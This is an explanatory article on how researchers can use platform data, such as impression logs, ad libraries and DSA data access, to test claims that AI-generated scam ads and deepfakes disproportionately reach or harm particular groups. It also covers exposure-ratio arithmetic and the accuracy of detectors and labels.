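# Researcher access to platform data for testing claims that synthetic content targets particular groups

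## What it means to say that synthetic content targets a group

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that someone has generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not it deceives anyone. It includes cartoons made with an image generator as well as deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a real person's face or voice. Journalists, campaigners and officials often claim that this content disproportionately targets groups such as women, older people, religious or ethnic minorities, or one party's voters. Social media companies hold most of the records that could test those claims. Researcher access to platform data refers to the laws, technical tools and informal arrangements that let outsiders study those records.

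### How a post or an advertisement reaches someone

A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses and orders the unpaid posts each user sees, largely by predicting what that user will watch, like or answer. With advertisements, the advertiser first chooses an audience, such as women over 50 in two named cities. This choice is called sender targeting. The platform then runs an automated auction among the advertisers competing for a given user's attention, and it favours ads that seem to match the user's interests. Many people in the chosen audience therefore never see the ad. Delivery skew is the difference between the people who could have seen an item and the people to whom the algorithm showed it.

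An impression is one showing of one item to one person, and researchers measure exposure by counting impressions. A million impressions may mean a million people who saw an ad once, or fifty thousand who saw it twenty times. Platforms keep an impression log, an internal record of which item went to which account, when and where. Outsiders almost never see this log. They more often use a research API, which lets approved researchers query some of a platform's data with code, or an ad repository, a searchable public archive of advertisements. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms to give researchers data on application.

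### Four claims in one verb

Someone who says that synthetic content "targets" a group may be making any of four claims:

- Depiction: the content portrays or attacks members of the group.
- Sender targeting: whoever placed the content chose the group as its audience.
- Delivery: the platform's algorithm showed the content to the group more often than to other people.
- Harm: the group suffered more from the content than other people did.

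Scholars as well as campaigners blur these claims. In the literature review *AI-generated visual disinformation and digital equity*, Putri (2026) writes that marginalised communities face "heightened exposure" to false images because of algorithmic targeting, which is a claim about delivery. Putri supports the related statement that algorithms disproportionately expose certain groups to misleading images by citing an article on consumer engagement in social media marketing and a trends report from Hootsuite, a marketing software company. Neither is a study of which groups see disinformation. Putri also concedes that empirical work on how algorithms disadvantage particular groups remains limited. The claim could still be true, but writing about marketing, or about prejudice in general, cannot provide the evidence it needs.

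Depiction is the easiest of the four to establish, because the evidence is the content itself. The most thorough example is *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, for which the Center for the Study of Organized Hate collected 1,326 AI-generated images and videos posted by 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Researchers checked each post by hand and sorted the collection by theme. Some images sexualised Muslim women, some illustrated conspiracy theories, and some showed Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps. The report leaves little doubt that these accounts used AI to attack Muslims, but it cannot show how common such material is on the platforms, because the Center chose accounts with a record of hateful posting and large followings.

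Who saw the images is a separate question. Of the 27.3 million "engagements" the Center counts, about 24 million are views on X. Sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most engagement, 6.7 million, and most of that must also be views, because the whole collection received only about 2.8 million likes, comments and shares. A view count does not identify the viewer. Given how the Center chose the accounts, much of the audience was probably followers who already shared the hostility. Muslims may have seen these posts less often than other Indians did, but the posts would still be an attack on them.

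With sexual deepfakes of women, the gap between who is depicted and who is exposed is even wider. The person who makes one usually wants other people to see it, and the woman in it may be among the last to find out. An impression log would list everyone who saw the video, and she might not be among them. A study that measured only how often women see sexual deepfakes could therefore find a low figure and wrongly conclude that women are not the target, when the harm to them comes from other people's viewing. Surveys capture some of this harm. The Center cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 percent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, though that figure combines men and women. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 adults in Britain and found that about 15 percent recalled seeing a harmful deepfake of any kind,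 and that women were significantly more likely than men to report fears about deepfakes. Fear is itself a harm, and it can affect one group more than another regardless of who sees the videos.

Evidence of sender targeting has to show what the sender chose. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found such evidence in the Ad Library, the ad repository of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its report *Broken Promises* identified 63 scam advertisers that had together run more than 150,000 political ads and spent $49 million. One of them, "Relief Eligibility Center", ran a deepfake of President Trump promising every American a $5,000 cheque, and the library showed that the advertiser had aimed it at men and women over 65 in more than 20 states. The ad depicts Trump and does not attack any older person. Meta's algorithm could not have favoured older users over younger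 ones when delivering the ad, because the advertiser had already excluded everyone younger. The library has no data on how many viewers lost money.

An ad's wording is weaker evidence of targeting than its audience settings. *Grandma got her gun* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, describes more than 20 pages that spent over $3.1 million on Meta ads for a gun permit that does not exist. Some of the ads used AI-generated images and cloned voices. According to the report, the ads often target senior citizens and veterans. Some slogans address veterans by name, which makes the intended audience fairly plain. But an advertiser can write for veterans and still set the audience to all adults, in which case the algorithm decides how many veterans see the ad.

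Delivery can favour a group that no sender chose. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal Meta documents that clicking on one scam ad tends to bring a user more, because Meta personalises ads by trying to match them to each user's interests (the Pulitzer Prizes reprint the reporting under *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The favoured group in this case is people who have clicked before, and a scammer need not know that they exist. The reporting contains no figures on age, but if older users click on such ads more often, the same mechanism would skew delivery by age without any advertiser selecting an age. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to scams.

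Harm can be unequal even when exposure is equal. If a student and a pensioner each see the same scam ad once, the pensioner can lose far more because she has savings to lose. Loss figures are therefore poor evidence of who saw the ad. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reports on a hearing about AI and fraud against older people, where the chairman of the Senate's committee on ageing said that Americans over 60 had lost $7.7 billion to scams in 2025. One witness described a fraud in which criminals cloned her daughter's voice. The $7.7 billion covers every sort of scam, with or without AI, including those that never involve a social media feed. Without a comparable figure for people under 60, it also can't show that older people lost more.

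### The Internet Research Agency

Outsiders have used platform data to settle a dispute about targeting at least once, in the case of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Kremlin-backed organisation that posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election. The IRA's material predates today's image and video generators, so the case is a precedent for the method, not an example of synthetic content.

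In late 2017, before a series of congressional hearings, Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company Alphabet each handed over posts, images and videos that they attributed to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The Senate Intelligence Committee passed the data to outside analysts, including the firm New Knowledge. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* records that the public had never before seen the unpaid posts in the set. The analysts put the operation's reach at 126 million people on Facebook and more than 20 million on Instagram. *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) announced the committee's conclusion that the IRA had targeted African-Americans more than any other group.

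That sentence rested on two kinds of evidence, which support different claims. More than 66 percent of the IRA's Facebook content contained a term related to race, according to WABE's *Senate Report*, an Atlanta radio station's account of the committee's findings, and this is evidence of what the content was about. The operatives also bought ads with location settings aimed mainly at African-Americans in large metropolitan areas, which is direct evidence of sender targeting. Neither fact establishes that the platforms' algorithms favoured Black users when they delivered the material. Nor do the 11.2 million engagements on the IRA's "Blacktivist" page, because the count does not show who engaged.

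The data the Senate received was also incomplete. Facebook handed over the posts from 81 Pages and information on 76 accounts that had bought ads, but it withheld posts from the IRA's other user accounts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New report on Russian disinformation, prepared for the Senate* (2018). The companies had also decided for themselves which accounts belonged to the IRA, so a ranking of targeted groups could leave out accounts aimed at some other audience. The committee saw the same emphasis in posts, ad locations, Instagram accounts and Twitter trends, which is stronger evidence than one company's posts would have been, and the missing accounts would have to look very different to overturn the result.

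### Scam advertisements and people over 65

The claim that AI-generated scam advertisements disproportionately reach people over 65 is about exposure. It means that older people see more of these ads than younger people do, relative to some fair baseline. The sender's targeting, the platform's algorithm, or both could produce that difference.

The largest official figure on scam advertising comes from *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026). The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, reported that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The finding is preliminary, so Meta may still contest it. Exposure is very large, but the Commission published no breakdown by age or any other characteristic, so the figure supports none of the four claims about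 older people or anyone else. The figure also covers scam ads of every kind, not just synthetic content. The Commission mentions AI-generated impersonations of public figures only as an example of the tactics whose risks it says Meta had not properly assessed.

*Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads* (2026), from the Alliance for Retired Americans, summarises a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse and fraud. Ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts drew an estimated 215 million views in a year, nearly three-quarters of them from users aged 65 and over. This is strong evidence that these particular ads went mostly to older people, but much weaker evidence for the general claim. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, chiefly serves people over 65, so the audience for a Medicare scam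 is almost by definition in that age group. A sample of fake job offers or concert tickets might lean towards the young. The figure also mixes ads that use AI with ads that do not. A fair test would cover scam ads of all types and use an exposure ratio to compare the two age groups' rates of exposure.

Meta holds most of what such a test requires. Its impression log shows which accounts received which ads, its account records contain the age that each user declared, and its advertising system stores the audience that each advertiser chose. The Commission can demand such records as a regulator, and it drew on Meta's replies to its requests for information, but a university has to apply for them. The public can see less. In the United States, as the Tech Transparency Project explains, Meta keeps ads about politics and social issues in the Ad Library for seven years but removes other ads when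 they stop running. The project could study its 63 scammers because they had registered as political advertisers. When Canadian researchers at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) investigated fake ads before an election, they found that advertisers had not declared many of the ads political, so the ads often did not appear in the library. The team had to rely on its own monitoring, keyword searches and a public tip line, and could not establish the scale of the problem.

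Records of money lost to scams are held outside the platforms, by banks, police forces and consumer agencies. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment scam losses in 2023, a figure also cited in the Reuters reporting on the Pulitzer Prizes page. This figure links losses to a company, but not to particular ads or to the ages of the victims. Making those links would require joining a bank's records to Meta's.

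There may be no record of whether an ad is synthetic. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose when they have digitally altered a real person's words or actions, but the Tech Transparency Project found no such disclosure in the deepfake ads it examined. Scammers have no reason to disclose that they used AI, so even a researcher with the full impression log would have to work out which ads were made with it.

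## State the claim as a measurable difference and list the data it needs

Suppose a researcher had Meta's full impression log, with every AI-generated scam ad in it correctly marked. She still could not say whether those ads disproportionately reach people over 65 until she had decided what to compare with what. The exposure ratio makes the comparison explicit. It is one group's rate of exposure to synthetic content divided by another group's:

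exposure ratio = (S₁ ÷ D₁) ÷ (S₂ ÷ D₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of synthetic content impressions each group received, and D₁ and D₂ are the totals used to turn those counts into rates. A ratio of 1 means equal exposure, and a ratio of 2 means the first group's rate is double the second's. The formula does not specify which totals to use as denominators, and that choice can reverse the result.

### One set of counts, three results

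Imagine a platform with the following (invented) figures for one month.

| | Over 65 | Aged 18 to 34 | Older ÷ younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 4 million | |
| Items each user sees | 200 | 600 | |
| All impressions | 200 million | 2.4 billion | |
| Impressions of synthetic scam ads | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 0.25 |
| Synthetic scam ads per user | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Synthetic scam ads as a share of all impressions | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |

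The younger group saw four times as many scam ads as the older group in total, but the same number per user. As a share of everything on their screens, scam ads were three times as common for the older group.

Each of these results is useful for a different question. A fraud team that wants to reduce the total number of scam impressions needs the raw count, which is higher among younger users partly because the platform has four times as many of them as older users. The rate per user shows how often the average older user sees these ads. The share of impressions shows how much of everything the platform showed to older people was a synthetic scam.

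The per-user ratio equals the per-impression ratio multiplied by the ratio of items each person sees, which here is 3 × (200 ÷ 600) = 1. Scam ads made up three times as large a share of older people's feeds, but older people saw only a third as many items, so the average number of scam ads per person was the same in both groups.

The per-user rate is the natural test of the claim that these ads reach older people more often, and the claim fails on the imaginary platform. The complaint that the platform fills older people's feeds with scams does hold there, because the better measure for it is the share of impressions. Separating the effect of the advertisers' choices from the algorithm's requires methods beyond these two rates.

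A researcher could instead divide by the number of ads each group sees. Suppose that each month, ads make up 60 of the 200 items each older user sees and 60 of the 600 items each younger user sees, and that synthetic scams make up 1 percent of the ads in each group. Measured against ads alone, the ratio is back to 1, and the threefold difference in the feed comes entirely from the platform showing older people a higher proportion of ads. A researcher could also divide by everyone in the age band, including people with no account. That would lower the older group's rate relative to the younger group's if a smaller share of older people than of younger people use the platform. A published ratio is hard to interpret unless its author states the denominator.

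### Other choices that change the result

When a study counts people reached instead of impressions, the result depends heavily on the time window. In another invented case, older users see an average of 0.6 scam ads a month and younger users 0.2, and the ads fall on people at random. In one month, about 45 percent of older users and 18 percent of younger users see at least one, a ratio of 2.5. Over a year, the figures rise to almost 100 percent and 91 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.1, even though the monthly rates are the same. A very short window may catch a single atypical campaign, such as a fake pension offer. Researchers should therefore fix the window before they look at the data.

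Averages also reveal little about the most exposed people. On the imaginary platform, an average of 0.6 ads per older user could mean that 600,000 people saw one ad each, or that 10,000 people saw sixty each. The second pattern is plausible for scams, given the Reuters reporting that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. Two groups could have the same average even if most of the heavily exposed people were in one of them. To detect this, researchers would need the share of each group that saw at least one ad and the share of impressions that went to the most exposed 1 percent.

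Groups overlap, so a difference in exposure by one trait, such as age, can appear as a difference by another, such as sex. Suppose that synthetic scams make up 0.3 percent of what people over 65 see and 0.1 percent of what younger people see, regardless of sex. Suppose also that users over 65 account for 60 percent of women's impressions but only 20 percent of men's. Scams then make up 0.22 percent of what women see and 0.14 percent of what men see. Comparing only by sex would show that women's exposure is about 1.6 times men's, although women and men of the same age see the same proportion of scams. Calculating separate rates for older women, younger women, older men and younger men avoids this problem, but it needs more data because each subgroup is smaller.

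Because the claim is about AI-generated scams, testing it also requires a comparison with scam ads that people made without AI. If those ads are also three times as common in older people's feeds, the age difference is a feature of scam advertising in general, and AI has not changed who sees it, though it might still have increased the number of ads for everyone. If the ratio for conventional scams is only 1.5, the ratio for synthetic scams is twice as high, and that difference needs explaining. The two sets need to cover the same kinds of scam, because a Medicare scam, for instance, would reach mostly older people with or without AI.

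A complete log has no sampling error, but most researchers have to work from samples, and scam ads are rare. On the imaginary platform, a random sample of 1,000 impressions from each group would contain on average three synthetic scams for the older group and one for the younger. More than a third of such samples from the younger group would contain none. If a sample contained exactly three and one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) would run from about 0.3 to 29, so older people might see far fewer scams than younger people or far more. With 100,000 impressions from each group, and about 300 scams for the older group and 100 for the younger, the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 3.8. These calculations treat impressions as independent, but one person may receive many of them, so the real uncertainty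 is larger.

### The records a test requires

A researcher can calculate the ratio from impressions by group, the denominators, and labels that mark which items are synthetic. Explaining why the ratio is high requires more records. The table lists both kinds of data and the claims each helps to test.

| Record | Claims it serves | Public? | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions of the content, by group | Delivery, harm | Partly, for some ads; not for unpaid posts | Nobody can say which group saw the content |
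| Total impressions and active users, by group | Delivery, harm | No | Only raw counts remain, and they mostly reflect the size of the group and its time online |
| Labels for synthetic content | All four | No complete set; researchers usually make their own, with some errors | The study measures scams, or political posts, in general |
| Senders' audience settings | Sender targeting, delivery | For some ads | A group that the advertiser chose looks like one that the algorithm favoured |
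| Eligible audience | Delivery | No | Delivery skew has no baseline |
| Ranking or auction scores | Delivery | No | A skew is visible, but not whether predicted interest, price or competing bids produced it |
| Removals and their timing | All four | Usually as totals only | The sample contains only the content that survived |
| The platform's own experiments | Delivery, sometimes harm | Rarely | Outsiders have to infer causes from correlations |

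The eligible audience is everyone who met the advertiser's settings and used the platform while the ad ran. Suppose every scammer on the imaginary platform had targeted all adults, and the two age groups were its only users. Older people would then be 20 percent of the eligible audience. They also received 20 percent of the scam impressions (600,000 of 3 million), so there is no delivery skew relative to the number of people. Delivery is still skewed toward them relative to the opportunities to show an ad, because their feeds made up less than 8 percent of all impressions.

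A test of harm also needs outside records of losses, which are not in the table. These records must cover the same people and period as the exposure data.

### Why view and like counts cannot fill the gap

Many posts carry a public view count, but it can't replace impressions by group because it doesn't show who watched. All of a video's 100,000 views might have come from elderly people, or none of them. Google's *Researcher Engagement* page, which describes the data that researchers can request under the DSA, lists a YouTube video's upload date, title, description, likes and view count, but nothing about its viewers. View counts can also be out of date. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) notes that the figures from TikTok's research API may lag behind the live ones by up to ten days.

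On some posts a researcher can see which accounts left likes and guess those people's ages, but likes are an unreliable measure of who saw a post because age groups can like posts at different rates. If one in 50 older viewers likes a post and one in 200 younger viewers does, a post with 100 likes from each group had about 5,000 older viewers and 20,000 younger ones, even though the likes are evenly split. To correct for this, the researcher would need each group's rate of liking, which she can calculate only from the impression data she lacks.

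### How removals bias a later sample

Researchers often collect posts weeks or months after people saw them, when many are no longer available. Bekavac and Mayer measured this loss with a sockpuppet account, which researchers run with a set profile and behaviour to record what a platform shows it. The account browsed TikTok before and just after the German election of February 2025, and they saved each post as it appeared. When they checked for the same posts between mid-February and early March, 17.7 percent were unavailable at the first check and 23.3 percent at the last.

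Depending on the check, between 32.5 and 42 percent of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays. Political posts disappeared much more often than others, with 53.57 percent still online at the last check, compared with 79.15 percent of non-political posts. The experiment used one account to deliberately seek out political content, so it can't give a rate for TikTok as a whole, but it shows that popularity doesn't prevent posts from disappearing.

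Larger collections show the same pattern. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), a study of millions of TikTok posts, found that 12 percent of posts had been deleted 26 days after posting and 20 percent after 215 days. In *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a collection of 743,588 TikTok posts about the same German election, 39.7 percent were no longer retrievable after 16 months. Creators had withdrawn about two-thirds of the missing posts, and the dataset classifies the rest, about 13 percent of the whole collection, as removed by the platform.

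TikTok reports a much lower figure, saying it removes fewer than 1 percent of videos in any quarter for breaking its rules. It also says about 94 percent of those removals come within 24 hours of posting. The earlier figure isn't directly comparable, because TikTok's covers videos on every subject and counts only rule violations. But if the 24-hour figure is right, a researcher who starts collecting a day after videos are posted will miss nearly everything that moderators took down.

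A dataset about moderation can lack the posts that moderators removed. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which covers several kinds of moderation, could not include the removed posts in its data on Reddit post removals. It instead contains comments from the affected forums, covering the three months before and the three months after a peak in removals in June 2022. These comments can show how users reacted to the removals, but not how many people in each age group had seen the posts.

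Removals lower the measured level of exposure, but they distort the exposure ratio only when the groups lose different shares of their impressions. Suppose younger people on the imaginary platform report scam ads more often, so the ads they see are removed sooner. By the time researchers collect the data, the removed ads account for 80 percent of the younger group's scam impressions and 40 percent of the older group's. The surviving ads make up 0.02 percent of what younger people saw and 0.18 percent of what older people saw. The measured ratio is therefore 9, but the true ratio is 3. If the ads older people see were removed faster, the measured ratio would be too low. The comparison with conventional scams can be distorted in the same way if moderators find AI-generated ads easier or harder to detect.

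A platform may remove ads by running the same searches that researchers use. Reuters reported, from internal documents, that Meta did this when Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library for scams (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. One memo recorded that staff found fewer than 100 in the final week and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States and Europe. Meta also made library searches show only active ads by default, which left out ads it had already blocked.

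Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect users from those ads. But Meta had searched hardest for the words that outsiders were using, so the results for those words no longer represented scam advertising as a whole. A researcher who sampled by the same keywords before and after the clean-up would measure a steep fall, but could not tell how much ads with different wording had also declined.

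### Records the platforms probably hold

Researchers who want the missing records have to ask for data they have never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this the "data standoff". Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller advised researchers to think beyond what research APIs return. She also recommended Jeff Allen's work mapping platforms' internal data at the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety.

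The fullest public description of platform data comes from Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2025) in *Platform Datasets*, written for the European Digital Media Observatory. They explain that companies commonly split their data into two kinds of table. An event table has one row per event, with columns in their example for the user, session, event type (such as a view or a like), post and time. A user table has one row per account, with details such as age, country and joining date. Both tables include each user's identification number, so an analyst can combine them.

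To compute the exposure ratio from these tables, the analyst keeps only the views from the chosen month, looks up each viewer's age in the user table, matches each post to a label that marks it as synthetic or not, and counts the rows for each combination of age and label. Motyl and colleagues also describe a method for unlabelled content. The analyst draws a random sample of views, so that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a post with one, and people label only the sampled posts. A random sample of posts would give both the same weight and would be a poor measure of what users saw.

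Motyl and colleagues' tables are illustrations, and companies' actual records differ. Their argument that such records exist rests partly on Mastodon, an open-source social network whose code anyone can read. Mastodon has more than 75 data tables and collects much less than its commercial rivals, so they reason that a very large platform almost certainly has anything that appears in Mastodon's tables. That is a sensible rule for posts, user reports and moderators' decisions, but it doesn't help with the age of viewers, because Mastodon collects neither age nor gender.

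The best evidence that a platform can count views by demographic group comes from Meta. Its *Other research tools and data catalogue* lists a dataset called URL Shares, which summarises the demographics of people who viewed web links on Facebook between January 2017 and October 2022. The dataset covers only links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times, so it can't be used to test a claim about scam ads. But Meta sells advertising by age, so it can presumably count ad views by demographic group too.

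Platforms may also hold labels for synthetic content. Bekavac and Mayer compared the data that Instagram sends to a user's browser with the data researchers receive. For a single post, they found 236 fields in the browser and 100 in Meta's research API. The names of some fields missing from the API suggested that they relate to detecting AI-generated content. Meta doesn't document these fields, so the names are only a clue, but they are a reason to ask for the company's labels as well as its impression data.

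The definitions behind such labels also matter. If Meta's "scam" category excludes misleading health adverts, so will a count of scam impressions by age. In *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?*, Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues asked members of a research alliance which questions they most wanted to answer with platform data, and many wanted to know how platforms classify users and content.

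Platforms may keep event data only briefly. In the example from Motyl and colleagues, the company keeps its event table for 30 days and its user table for 90. Actual retention periods depend on company policy, the law or the employee who created the table. Motyl and colleagues add that when companies remove a post, they tend to delete all the data attached to it unless they leave a marker. A study of last year's scam ads may therefore be impossible even with the platform's full cooperation, so researchers should ask early whether the records for the period they need will survive.

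EU law now requires very large platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but so far these give little detail. Meta's mentions a few existing research datasets but no impression log. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* page sorts its example datasets by type of risk, such as illegal content or elections. Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. By August 2026, GESIS's *Data Catalogue Monitor* had recorded 655 changes and classed only 45 as significant.

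The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the rules for researchers' data requests, states that catalogues need not be exhaustive and that researchers may apply for data the catalogues don't list. Its examples of data to request include individual histories of exposure to content, ad-targeting data, the results of platforms' tests of new features, and archives of moderated content. These cover much of what a test of the scam claim would need.

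How much detail to request depends on the measure. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, questioned 116 researchers for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It found that 57 percent expected to ask for anonymous data on individuals and 45 percent for aggregate statistics. The exposure ratio needs only aggregate daily impressions by age band, sex, country and label, with the matching totals. To find a heavily exposed minority, a researcher needs to know how impressions are distributed across users, but not necessarily a record for each person. She could ask the platform how many users in each age band saw zero, one, two to five, or more than five synthetic scam ads that month.

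## Label synthetic content and assign people to groups

To count the synthetic scam ads that each age band saw, Meta would need to know which ads were synthetic and how old each user was. In practice, companies and researchers estimate both. Most errors in these estimates make a real difference between groups look smaller than it is, but some create a difference where none exists.

### Marks from the software that made the content

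Some generators write provenance metadata, a record of how a file was made, into the file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Other generators add a watermark, a faint signal in the pixels, sound or wording. A surviving mark is strong evidence that an item is synthetic, but a missing one proves little because screenshots discard metadata and many generators never add a mark.

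Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems that were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. The duty also covers text, and in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

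These rules don't help with a study of ads from early 2026, and they will help little with later ads if scammers strip the marks. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them but exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, as Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026).

### What platforms label

Nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, say they find AI content by reading such marks, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Auditors have tested this by uploading AI content. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half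 and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Labelling depended heavily on which tool generated the content. In the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Two groups could therefore see the same number of synthetic images but different numbers of labelled ones, only because the images came from different tools.

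Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test with ten generators. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61 percent of uploads that carried standard marks, and commonly stripped the marks afterwards. Researchers who download a post therefore often can't read its mark, and should ask the platform what its systems detected at upload.

Labelling was worse for content that other people posted. The same team collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI-related terms and topics such as elections, and experts examined 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the posts the experts judged to be deepfakes, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts counted realistic fakes made by any technique, including photo editing and computer graphics, so some of the unlabelled fakes may not have involved AI.

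How researchers collect posts can also hide labels. When *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined TikTok and Instagram, Instagram's browser version showed no AI labels, so anyone collecting its posts through a browser would have recorded a labelling rate of zero.

Platforms may hold other labels that users never see. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a social media company ran on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. The engineers used the results to find accounts that posted excessive amounts of AI content. They then demoted these accounts' posts for new and "marginal" users, except when the accounts had high engagement. If older people are overrepresented among the marginal users, this policy would lower their exposure to AI content. A researcher at such a company would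 need the detector's scores and the rules for acting on them.

### Detectors, crowds and human coders

A detector is a program that classifies items as synthetic or real, and its accuracy has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic items it flags, and specificity is the share of real items it leaves unflagged. A detector with 98 percent specificity therefore wrongly flags 2 percent of real items.

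Developers' own test scores are a poor guide to either number. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced a set of 10,000 images from four social media platforms because detectors that do very well on standard test sets tend to do far worse on content shared online. A harder test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), used 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten purpose-built visual detectors flagged an average of 27.6 percent of the synthetic images and 11.6 percent of the photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, averaged 51.9 percent and 5.6 percent. The most accurate of these, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, flagged 60 percent of the synthetic images and 1.6 percent of the photographs.

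Even these figures may overstate performance, because Yu and colleagues could include only fakes that someone had already exposed. Some models' training data may also have included the images or reports about them.

The general-purpose models partly relied on the words around a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images to remove the surrounding post, these models' average sensitivity fell by 12.8 percentage points, while the visual detectors' rose by 5. They also tested 20 pairs, each an original photograph and a copy with a small AI edit. In 17 pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both images as real. A scam ad that changes only a newsreader's lips is a similar edit, though they tested only still images.

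Detectors also lose accuracy as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X, half of them synthetic and half real photographs with misleading captions. One detector, RINE, flagged 74.7 percent of the synthetic images from early 2023 but only 39.3 percent of those from late 2025. A study that used RINE over that whole period could have detected a steady number of synthetic images while the true number almost doubled.

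Their images came from Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers on X write corrections to misleading posts. Chrysidis and colleagues used keywords and an AI model to sort more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated content. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91 percent of the labels for AI-generated images and 87 percent of those for AI-generated videos. The notes therefore provide fairly accurate labels for the posts they cover.

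Notes cover only some synthetic content, partly because volunteers have little reason to write one about a harmless AI image, such as a picture of a cat. The median time to a first note on an AI-generated video was 11.3 hours, and only 36 percent of these videos received a note on which raters reached agreement. Chrysidis and colleagues also cite research showing that the most active tenth of contributors write about 58 percent of notes. Synthetic posts in languages those contributors don't read, or in communities they don't follow, may never receive a note.

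Human coders who have time to trace an image to its source are still the usual standard for judging the other methods. Viewers without that time are less reliable, and their errors depend on who they are. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues showed short videos to 2,016 Americans without warning them that some were deepfakes. Participants were generally better at classifying videos of people who resembled them in age, sex or race. A team of coders in their twenties might therefore make more mistakes about videos of elderly people than about videos of young people.

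### How false alarms hide a difference

Suppose synthetic content makes up 1 percent of what one group sees and 2 percent of what another group sees. A researcher labels every impression with a detector that has 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. Of 10,000 impressions in the first group, the detector flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 198 of the 9,900 others, for a measured rate of 2.88 percent. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 200 synthetic impressions and 196 of the 9,800 others, for a measured rate of 3.76 percent. The second group's true rate is twice the first group's, but its measured rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

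The problem gets worse as the content gets rarer. On the imaginary platform from earlier, synthetic scams made up 0.3 percent of what older people saw and 0.1 percent of what younger people saw. The same detector would flag 2.26 and 2.09 percent, so the measured ratio would be 1.08 instead of 3.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to real detectors. The last column shows the ratio each detector would measure if the true rates were 1 and 2 percent. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) built one of the detectors for *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* and tested it on 1,220 images from the posts they were studying.

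| Detector | Synthetic images flagged | Real images wrongly flagged | A true ratio of 2 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 90% | 2% | 1.31 |
| Detector from Livernoche and colleagues | 77.9% | 0.8% | 1.49 |
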